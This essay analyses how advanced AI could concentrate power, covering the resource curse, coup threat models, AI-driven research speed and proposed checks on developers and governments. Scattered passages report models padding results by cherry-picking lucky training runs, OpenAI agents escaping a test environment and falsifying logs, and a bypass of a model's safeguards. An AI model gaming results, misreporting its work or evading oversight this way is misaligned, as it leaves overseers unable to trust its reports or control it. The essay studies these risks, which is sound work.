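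Being needed protects people only if they can refuse to work. King Leopold needed Congolese villagers to collect his rubber, so his soldiers held their wives hostage to make them work. If a machine could have gathered the rubber, he would have had little reason to coerce them. Automation therefore takes the most protection from people who can already strike or resign.

Secrets are also harder to keep when many people must know them. Suppose a government runs an illegal programme, and each person who knows about it has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing it. If a thousand people must know, the chance that nobody exposes it is less than 1 percent (0.995 to the power of 1,000). If AI systems do most of the work and only ten people know, the chance is 95 percent. The figure for a thousand people is probably too low, since officials choose people they trust, and Project SHAMROCK stayed secret for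 decades with an entirely human staff. An AI system might also refuse an illegal order or report it, but the people who train it strongly influence whether it would.

### Workers who always obey

The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* uses these figures to show that large undertakings have needed many people, whom their leaders have had to keep at least fairly content. With enough capable AI, a small group could do as much work without them.

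*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies this to coups, which normally need some soldiers to take part and many more to stand aside. Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI systems that obey one leader instead of the law, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the most capable models. 80,000 Hours admits that such scenarios may sound far-fetched. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and armies have good reason to be careful with autonomous weapons. But a government that fears a rival might deploy these weapons before testing them properly.

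In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition could cause the loss of human control it was supposed to prevent, without any coup. Economies and states have mostly served people because they depended on people's work and cooperation. Once AI is cheaper than human labor, a company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps its human officials may fall behind its rivals. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, and none requires a dramatic advance in AI, but together they leave people with little influence.

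*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is a weakness because people who lose their jobs to AI can still vote, and American voters have already blocked data centres over much smaller grievances. The scenario therefore needs an explanation of why voters would not stop the process while they still could. One possible reason is that voters in each country would fear falling behind other countries.

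Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine examine the same danger through government budgets in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to have bad governments. A government funded by taxes needs educated, healthy workers to pay them, whereas one funded by oil can neglect its people and still pay its army. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect wherever it earns money without workers.

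Hadshar puts oil's share of government revenue at 30 percent in Norway and 70 percent in the Gulf states. If a general strike halved all other revenue, Norway's government would lose 35 percent of its income and a Gulf government 15 percent. A government that got 95 percent of its revenue from AI companies would lose only 2.5 percent if a strike halved the other 5 percent.

The owners of AI might still look after people they don't need. Commenters on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* disagree about how likely this is. One argues that AI could create so much wealth that even slightly generous owners could support everybody else with a tiny fraction of their fortunes. Another expects the payments to shrink each year, since nobody could make the owners keep them up. The history of the textile mills gives both views some support, because Parliament protected children who could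 neither vote nor strike, but only after about sixty years. 80,000 Hours notes that rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to repress people, although it doesn't find this very reassuring.

### Governments that live on oil

Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of Drago and Laine's argument. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's reliance on oil exports with how democratic it was five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10, allowing for income and several other differences. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil governments could keep taxes low and buy support, they could spend more on repression, and their people were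 slower to move into the kinds of work that help them organise.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons mix up the effects of oil with those of all the other differences between countries such as Kuwait and Denmark. The Gulf monarchies were not democracies before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as it depended more on oil and minerals. They found no such tendency, and in many of their calculations countries became slightly more democratic.

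Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long period Haber and Menaldo studied hid a change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies owned most of the oil industry in poorer countries and took much of the profit, but governments then nationalised it. When Andersen and Ross divided the same data at about that time, oil seemed to hinder democracy in the later period. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on who receives the money. AI profits would pose a greater danger to democracy in countries where the government owns the AI companies or depends on taxing them.

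Ross's later work suggests that oil mostly helps existing dictators survive, and the evidence that it destroys established democracies is much weaker. By analogy, AI revenue would be more likely to keep an autocrat in power than to create one in an established democracy such as Norway. But the comparison may understate the danger from AI. Oil replaces taxpayers as a source of revenue, but even the richest oil monarchies still depend on soldiers and officials, whom AI could also replace.

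### Armies that need fewer soldiers

Military technology has already changed how many soldiers a state needs. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage collected data on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies became much larger in the nineteenth century, when railways let states move and feed huge numbers of men. They shrank in the late twentieth century, when missiles and guided weapons could strike accurately from far away. The researchers found little sign that the French Revolution, which is often credited with creating the mass army, raised the level of mobilisation.

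The study measures the size of armies but does not test whether large armies gave ordinary people more power. Other evidence suggests they sometimes did. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women over 30 in 1918, after millions of men without a vote had served in the First World War. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage argue elsewhere that governments found it hard to refuse to tax the rich when they sent poor men to fight. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, partly because it was conscripting 18-year-old men.

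However, Prussia relied on conscripts for a century without becoming a democracy, and Sweden adopted universal suffrage soon after the First World War, in which it had not fought. The end of the mass army has not ended democracy either. The US armed forces shrank from about 9 percent of the population in 1945 to about 0.4 percent now, and the country has had no conscription since 1973. People who gained the vote when the army needed them kept it afterwards. This is perhaps the best historical evidence against the fear that automation could undermine democracy, though governments still needed those people as workers and taxpayers.

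### Facial recognition and protest

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, studies AI that governments already use against protest. The four economists identified 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 and compared them with records of almost three million government purchases. After unrest in an area, local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology and high-resolution cameras.

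It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because the places that bought most also had the most unrest. The researchers therefore used changes in the weather, which affect how much people protest and which the authorities don't control. Weather that favoured protest added less unrest in areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than it did elsewhere. The researchers concluded that the technology suppressed protest, but they could not estimate precisely by how much.

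Competition among suppliers did not help the protesters. Companies that won a government contract produced about 49 percent more software products over the following two years, including some for commercial customers. The Chinese government thus strengthened an industry that could sell it better surveillance.

Facial recognition has not made protest impossible. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against the government's severe pandemic restrictions. Within weeks the government abandoned most of the restrictions, though it had other reasons, including their cost. The police later used cameras and the demonstrators' phones to trace some of them. So far, the technology seems to make protest rarer and more dangerous without ending the government's need to take it seriously.

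### What a three-month lead is worth

Customers and allies can turn to a rival only if the rival has something comparable to offer. Closed AI models have recently been only a few months ahead of open ones, but the same lead would be a larger gap in capability if AI progress sped up.

If AI progress became ten times faster and the follower still reached each level three months after the leader, the gap would equal

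$$3 \text{ months} \times 10 = 30 \text{ months}$$

of progress at the old pace. That is roughly the interval between OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5, released in August 2025. A country that relied on the follower to defend its computer networks would be using something like GPT-4 against an attacker with GPT-5.

Whether the lag stays at three months depends on how followers catch up. If they have to wait for the leader to release a model and then build data centres to match it, the lag might not shrink. If AI speeds up every step of copying tenfold, the lag falls to about nine days and the gap in ability stays the same. In the worst case, only the leader speeds up tenfold. Each month it would gain nine extra months of progress at the old pace, so after half a year its lead would have grown from three months of progress to 57.

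Overseers have the same problem with time. California took nearly four months to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. If AI progress were ten times faster, the technology would advance as much in those four months as it now does in forty, and the court would be considering evidence about models nobody used any more. Congressional elections are held every two years, and between them the technology would advance as much as it would in twenty years at today's pace.

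METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guesses that the use of AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast, a competitor three months behind has as much progress to make up as one six months behind did at the old pace.

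Employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, and the contrast with the twofold figure shows why, since someone can write code twelve times faster and still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic has not released the models behind the acceleration. Competitors therefore cannot buy them, although OpenAI and others have internal models of their own. Outsiders also cannot see most of the evidence, because Anthropic removed much of what METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing it could give others "a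 roadmap" for going faster. He may be right, but withholding the evidence means that the public has to trust METR's judgement on a question that affects everyone.

### How much AI research can AI do?

A company could pull far ahead of its competitors if its AI got good enough to improve itself with little human help, since each improvement would speed up the next. The company would also need fewer researchers, leaving fewer people who might resign or talk to a journalist. Evidence conflicts on how close AI is to improving itself this way.

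In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. They wrote eight new research tasks, such as selecting data to train a language model, and recruited 24 human experts. In each attempt, a human or a model decided what to try and what to conclude, while the same AI coding agent carried out the work on a single specialised chip. This separated judgement about experiments from programming skill. Humans and models were scored on how much computing time they needed to match a given result. If the best expert on a task needed 20 hours of computing time and a model needed 10, the model was twice as efficient.

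Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for a human. The best models' efficiency doubled about every fourteen months before December 2025 and about every three months afterward. The quality of their final results, regardless of the time taken, doubled about every fifteen months throughout, so the newest models have mainly become quicker at reaching good answers.

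The tasks also suited AI, because each had a clear score that the model could check quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency roughly halved, though four tasks are too few to be conclusive. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a truly new idea, but none of the human submissions did either, so this doesn't show that the experts were more inventive.

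*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that required invention. The researchers chose a method, recently discovered by humans, by which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. They gave two models that had never seen the method 3,000 hours each of computing time on specialised chips to devise something as good. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

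Both models made their work look better than it was by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the ones that did well by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A company that has to check everything its AI researchers report still needs human researchers, so for now the models' dishonesty gives those people some protection from being replaced.

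In another study, agents worked for six days on questions from two unpublished research papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would for a conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents ran hundreds of experiments without help but kept pursuing ideas that weren't working. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the study team's own account, argues that most tests miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else tackles their question.

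These findings are more compatible than they look. AI is now very good at trying variations and measuring the results, which is a large part of research, but it is still poor at deciding what is worth inventing. Its current abilities are enough for a company to move about twice as fast, but the company probably can't dismiss its researchers until AI can also decide what to invent.

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project predicted that this would soon change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that by the end of 2027 a company would probably rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. METR's report was their most important evidence. Less than three months earlier,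 even in the most aggressive of their models, the chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November was under 4 percent.

The group has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. In December 2025 it put superintelligence at 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in their original scenario, and later raised this figure to 75 percent. The forecast has shifted by years within twelve months and may shift again, but it moved to an earlier date because of new data from inside a leading developer, which is better evidence than anyone had before.

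Others are more cautious. TheZvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 percent. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that AI's effect on its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to keep itself going. Otherwise, each improvement is smaller than the last, and a leader gets a temporary boost that its competitors can match.

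### Would one company outgrow the rest?

Robin Hanson thinks it very unlikely that a single company will outgrow everyone else. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, and he expects a transition, perhaps to an economy run mostly by AI, after which it could double every few months. But he thinks the transition would take about a decade and involve many ventures, each a small part of the whole. People might lose control of some of them, he writes, but humans in general would do fine, because no single venture would be large enough to threaten the rest.

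According to Hanson, for one venture to overtake the world, it would have to discover something extraordinarily powerful, keep everyone else from using it while it grew, and manage its enormous organisation much better than any large organisation does now. He doesn't think the sheer intelligence of AI changes this reasoning. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk*, he notes that economists already base most of their theories on imaginary people who never make a mistake.

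Whether a company could use advanced AI to outgrow the rest of the world depends heavily on whether it can keep others from getting the same technology. No company today has 1 percent of the world's income. If one did, and its income doubled every year while the rest of the world's doubled every fifteen years, it would earn as much as everyone else combined after about seven years. If its income doubled every three months, this would take about twenty months. If its customers and rivals got the same technology and grew just as fast, its share would stay at 1 percent.

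The entrepreneur Liron Shapira disputes Hanson's method in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023). He argues that people would predict the effects of a 100-megaton bomb on New York by working out what the bomb does, not by using past rates of economic growth. He thinks they should likewise ask what a superintelligent system could do, and he believes it could build its own highly productive economy from scratch. In his view, it would not need customers or suppliers, so competition in the ordinary economy could not restrain it. He also thinks such a system could easily coordinate its own activities.

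In the comments on the essay, someone who is evidently Hanson replies that Shapira assumes what he needs to prove. He argues that a system becomes superintelligent only after it has pulled ahead, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control it earlier. He adds that Shapira offers no other basis for estimating how fast things will happen. Another commenter answers that developers often don't know what their models can do, even after training them.

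Hanson has the stronger argument about how a lead begins. Innovations have spread between AI companies within months, and Shapira gives no evidence that this will stop. But the Hugging Face attack supports the commenter, since OpenAI's models had been hiding their activity from the company. In the reply, Hanson also assumes that trouble starts when the owners lose control. Owners who notice that their system is pulling ahead and remain in full control of it could use it to exploit other people.

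### How quickly institutions adopt AI

Even a company with a huge technical lead would gain little power over armies and offices that were not yet using its technology. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that widespread adoption will take decades. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguishes three stages in which people invent a method, build useful products with it, and adopt those products across society. Narayanan's examples are language models for the first stage, code editors built on them for the second, and, as an early case of the third, people using these editors to make simple apps.

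Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity. Their owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, and only much later rebuilt their factories around small ones. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because of regulation and organisations' caution. If they are right, rulers will still need soldiers and officials for a long time, and existing institutions will have time to adapt. Aalborg University, which assigns the essay to students of AI policy, points out that a government that agrees with the essay can mostly adapt the rules it already has.

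*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. Electric motors replaced muscles and steam engines, but their owners still needed people to decide what to make. A slow transition would give people more time to notice and object, but it would not answer Kulveit and his colleagues, whose scenario is already gradual.

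Adoption may also be fast where it matters most for these checks. An AI developer can use a new model in its own research the day training ends, and Anthropic's acceleration came from using its models this way. An intelligence agency can adopt a system in secret, without persuading customers or waiting for an inspector. Chinese cities installed facial recognition within a few years. A hospital might take twenty years to trust an AI surgeon, even if the local police already use AI to identify everyone who enters it.

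### Why power might stay spread out

80,000 Hours thinks extreme power concentration is one of the world's most pressing problems, but lists several reasons it may never happen. AI abilities might stop improving, although METR saw nothing that would stop progress over the next twelve months and said it had little confidence in this. AI might do little to speed up its own development, as Naam expects. Developers might also come to rely less on expensive training and more on giving models extra computing time when people use them, which would make it cheaper for new companies to compete.

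AI could also strengthen the checks. Cheap AI advisers might help a tenant understand her lease, a journalist read fifty thousand pages of company records, or a government find out what its citizens want. Such help would have given DuPont's neighbours a better chance, but only after someone had obtained the documents. 80,000 Hours warns that if a few companies supplied most of the advisers, the advice might subtly favour those companies, intentionally or not.

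Most of those who hold power today, including voters, legislators, generals and rival companies, stand to lose if one group takes it all. They will resist newcomers if they can tell what is happening. This reasoning is Madison's, and it is strongest when an AI company tries to dominate a government. It is weaker when the government itself is gathering power, because many of the people who could resist would be its own officials, and some would expect to share in the gains.

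Finally, anyone who wants to use AI to seize power has to trust it not to turn on them. OpenAI's agents left their test environment and falsified their logs, which would worry an aspiring dictator as much as it worries a regulator. But this protection lasts only as long as AI remains unreliable. Research that makes AI systems safer by getting them to do what their owners want would also give a dictator AI soldiers that never refuse orders.

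## Can the two checks be strengthened on purpose, and at what cost?

80,000 Hours recommends training AI systems to follow the law. An AI soldier that put the law above obedience to its owner would refuse to help with a coup. Other writers have proposed ways to strengthen regulators, citizens and competitors. Nobody has tried most of these ideas on advanced AI, so the evidence for them comes largely from other fields.

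### AI that obeys the law

Law-following AI would restore some of the protection people lose when machines replace soldiers and officials who could refuse illegal orders. But a developer could secretly train a model to serve somebody else, so 80,000 Hours also recommends auditing models for hidden loyalties.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei wants fully autonomous weapons to be subject to court orders and legislation instead of blindly obeying a commander. This could be done by giving a court or legal panel an "off switch", by having developers train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight, or both. He would ban any use of these weapons against Americans within the United States.

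The locks on American nuclear weapons are a partial precedent for Amodei's switch. Patell and Guest (2026) cite them in *Demonstrating Restraint* as evidence that armed forces can credibly lock a weapon against unauthorised use. But the locks help a government control its own weapons, while the switch would let a court overrule the government.

A switch also needs a rule about who can use it. Suppose three judges hold keys, and a foreign enemy or a usurper has a 10 percent chance of corrupting each one. If any one judge can stop the weapons, the foreign enemy has a 27 percent chance of disabling the country's defences. If all three must agree to stop them, the usurper has the same 27 percent chance of keeping the weapons running, since he needs to corrupt only one judge. If any two can stop them, both risks fall to about 3 percent. This assumes that corrupting one judge doesn't make it easier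 to corrupt the next, which was not true in Montesinos's Peru. The judges would also have to decide within hours, because a coup can be over in days.

A leader who can rewrite or reinterpret the law has less to fear from law-following AI. A law-following AI analyst would probably have helped the NSA collect Americans' telephone records, because a court had secretly approved the collection. Patell and Guest also point out that developers can't yet train models to refuse reliably, and that anyone who holds a model's parameters can cheaply undo that training.

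### Testing with the power to block a release

Amodei would model oversight of AI developers on the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to approve a new airliner before it carries passengers. A government agency or government-authorised private evaluators would test the largest AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only over these dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism. Overseers would then see a problem and act on it before it caused harm, which they rarely managed with earlier technologies.

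Flying has become very safe under this system, but the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Airlines answered to more than one regulator, which helped because China and the EU grounded the model before the FAA did.

Members of Congress have seen two versions of a blocking power. One is in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, which CFO Dive describes. The other is in a draft that Anthropic circulated privately, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes its terms.

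| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Department, on a written finding | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| When | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
| Who tests it | Evaluators with a licence that the government can revoke | Evaluators who register but need no licence |

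Both versions allow private evaluators, and Anthropic's lets developers pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat support his prediction. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely passed plants that broke the limits. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became much more honest, and the factories cut their pollution.

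The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this problem. Besides the licences, it orders Congress's auditors to report every year on whether evaluators remain independent of the companies they test, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. But the government would still have to wait until a catastrophe was imminent before acting. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent evaluation and supports the bill, wants officials to be able to make a company fix weaknesses earlier. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in known damage, so it might not have met either bill's threshold.

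A federal law may weaken states' power to regulate AI. The FRONTIER Act began as part of a larger package. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the package would override state laws on how developers build models, and that the override would last three years unless Congress extended it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the package the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance as written because it overrode so much state law.

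### Three weeks in June

The US government has already used export controls to block a release. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their launch. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that another company, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, but took both models offline. Two weeks later the department let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

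The government acted within days, while regulators in most of the historical cases took years or decades. But no judge reviewed the evidence, and neither side explained what Anthropic had changed to satisfy officials. The department also decided who got the model first. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who supported safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic also had to promise to work with the government on future model releases.

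The same administration had been fighting Anthropic over its Pentagon contract since February, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the decision was about safety or punishment. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request in the same month, which suggests that officials weren't only trying to punish Anthropic. Still, the episode is a good argument for requiring a judge's approval, even though Anthropic would benefit from that requirement.

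### The same AI for citizens and overseers

Amodei also proposes that anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory penalty, should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that case. Americans already have a right to a lawyer in criminal trials, but generally not in hearings about benefits or deportation.

Two British cases suggest that a capable adviser would most help people who face the state alone, as benefit claimants usually do. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) reports that a fraud-detection system wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims, and that claimants had no meaningful way to contest the result because staff relied on the same opaque system. In 2020 the government also used an algorithm to assign exam grades, but dropped it within days. The students had all received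 their grades at once, so they could compare them and protest together.

Even if citizens had equally capable models, an agency might run a thousand copies against a citizen's one. Citizens also can't contest surveillance they don't know about. Legislators and auditors are better placed to discover it, and 80,000 Hours suggests giving them the best AI systems when wider access would be unsafe. It offers no evidence that this would work, and Congress has neglected its own expertise before. In 1995 it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science since the 1970s. Legislators who learn of surveillance can also do little if they aren't free to speak about it, as the senators who knew about the NSA's collection of telephone records found.

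### Making technology spread

In *Balance of power*, Vitalik Buterin proposes that governments force companies to share more of their technology. He cites the EU's rule that phones must use a standard charging port, and bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. He also suggests higher taxes on more proprietary products. He wants people to be able to build products that connect to a dominant company's service without its permission, such as an alternative app for a social network.

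The Bell System shows why patent sharing and network access work best together. Free patents did not help anyone sell a rival telephone until regulators also made Bell connect it to the network.

For AI, the risk of strengthening competition depends on what companies have to share. If users could move their conversation histories and custom tools to another developer, they could leave more easily, and nobody would gain a dangerous capability. Forcing developers to publish their best models would also give those models to criminals, and no later government could undo the release. Buterin relies on better defences to make wide access safe, but a government could require portability now and wait for those defences before requiring companies to share more.

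### Bargaining over data

AI developers still need people to produce new information, which gives those people some power if they organise. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that because copying information costs almost nothing, competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of the value goes to whoever has the capital to exploit it. They want journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to pool their data in trusted organisations, which would negotiate with developers over payment and permitted uses.

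This is Galbraith's countervailing power applied to data. Competition authorities might treat such an organisation as an illegal cartel, so Vincent and colleagues ask them to declare it lawful. Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation alone would be enough, given the industry's political influence. They don't think open models would be enough either, since closed ones may stay ahead and profiting from any model takes capital. In a footnote, they concede that organised producers could form a harmful cartel.

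A 2023 Canadian law required large platforms to bargain with news publishers. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta blocked news on its Canadian services, presumably because a social network needs news less than a search engine does.

AI developers may be more like Meta. They have already copied most of the public internet, so producers can withhold only what they have not yet published. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, so authors have little to withhold once a book is on sale. Hospitals are in a stronger position because their records are private, as are newspapers because they have news they have not yet published.

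### Dividing authority

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues treat some AI systems as a fourth power alongside the people, the state and business, and want to divide authority among the four much as Madison divided it among branches of government. Under their proposal, local communities could veto the use of AI in their area, and independent bodies could demand documents and impose sanctions. The law would reserve some decisions, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims, for humans, and would provide the public with AI systems that no company controls.

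A local veto would give a community more power than an environmental impact statement, to which it has been compared. In the United States, an impact statement only requires an agency to study the damage, and a community can't use one to reject a project. The recent local votes against data centres aren't a veto on use either, because a company can serve the same town from elsewhere.

The proposal that an AI system's authority should expire unless legislators renew it has a better precedent. The legal provision behind the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records was due to expire in June 2015, which forced Congress to vote on it, and Congress ended the collection. Congress had renewed the provision several times before Snowden's leak, so expiry dates help most when legislators know what they are renewing.

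Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept that companies could capture the new bodies, and they limit their scheme to liberal democracies. They also describe AI as an actor, which could help its owners avoid blame. They say they don't mean that AI is a legal person, but OpenAI has already described the attack on Hugging Face as something no human directed.

### Somebody always gains

| Proposal | Condition it mainly restores | Whom it restrains | Who gains power |
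|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI and a court's off switch | The powerful need others | Leaders and commanders | Judges, AI developers |
| Testing and blocking | Action comes in time | Developers | Government departments, evaluators |
| Equal AI help | Someone can impose a cost | Officials | Citizens, suppliers of the AI |
| AI for legislators and auditors | People can see the conduct | Governments and developers | Legislators, auditors |
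| Forced sharing | Alternatives exist | Leading companies | Smaller rivals, dangerous users |
| Bargaining over data | The powerful need others | Developers | Organisations that hold data |
| Divided authority | Someone can impose a cost | Governments and companies | Local communities, new oversight bodies |

A department that can block a company's models can also ask for favours in return for approving them. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Amodei, who runs a company that such oversight would restrain, doubts that powerful AI can safely be left entirely to companies or to governments, and wants checks on both.

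Lawmakers can reduce this danger by giving overseers the power to stop a technology without the power to use it. A judge who can switch off an army's weapons can't deploy them, whereas an official who can take over a developer's computers gains everything the developer had. But the power to stop a technology can still give overseers influence, as it did when Anthropic promised to cooperate over future models to get two existing ones back.

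Wide access to a new technology weakens both companies and governments but strengthens anyone who wants to cause harm. Sharing it with a limited group reduces that danger. If one holder in a million would cause a catastrophe in a given year, giving a dangerous tool to 5,000 legislators, judges, auditors and their staff creates a yearly risk of about 0.5 percent, compared with 63 percent for a million holders. Letting them use it only on supervised computers could lower the risk further. The group would have to include political opponents of the government, because otherwise the government would in effect be sharing only with itself.

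### A coalition, or nobody in charge

Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and denies them to adversaries. Members would defend one another and would have to reject AI-powered repression. He hopes the benefits would attract more countries until the whole world had joined. He considers the alternative very dangerous, because a country even three years behind in AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

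Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI and teaches at Harvard, argues that "no one entity should be in charge", whether it is a government, a safety-conscious developer or a well-behaved AI. He was writing in a personal capacity in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026). He notes that governments have often used threats to justify taking away freedom, and that some of the threats were real. There were Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and terrorists when the NSA collected telephone records, but he thinks the loss of liberty was not worth it. He also doubts that centralised means can produce a decentralised future, since revolutions often end in dictatorship.

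Barak is replying to an earlier essay by Amodei, and the two agree that democracies need checks and balances at home. They differ more over whether one side should first secure a lead. Barak doesn't explain how to stop a dangerous user once nobody has a monopoly. His model is the personal computer, which moved computing out of large institutions because it was small and cheap, but he acknowledges that the best AI systems are becoming larger and more expensive.

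Amodei's mechanism would do little to restrain the coalition's strongest member. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the ban on repression would depend on the others' willingness to expel an offender. They could hardly expel the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. The coalition would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. When European powers agreed in 1890 to keep modern firearms out of much of Africa, they too gave a humanitarian reason. Unlike that agreement, Amodei's plan would let outsiders join, but those who couldn't or wouldn't meet the conditions would be at the members' mercy.

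### Reassuring rivals

A country that expects to fall too far behind to catch up might attack while it still can. Patell and Guest therefore look for ways the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A rival has good reason to doubt even a sincere promise, because overwhelming power would change the United States' incentives, and its next government might have different aims.

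Expensive gestures don't solve the problem. Suppose an aggressive government spends S now to look peaceful, would gain G from attacking later, and would pay a penalty C for breaking its word. It ends up with G − S − C if it attacks and with −S if it doesn't, so it attacks whenever

$$G > C$$

S has dropped out, so an aggressive government would gladly spend the money and wait. To deter it, the penalty for attacking has to exceed what it would gain. Patell and Guest suggest, as a speculative option, keeping many American AI chips in a foreign country. The United States could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Chips worth $500 billion would deter only a government that valued victory at less than that, and the United States might take them back by force.

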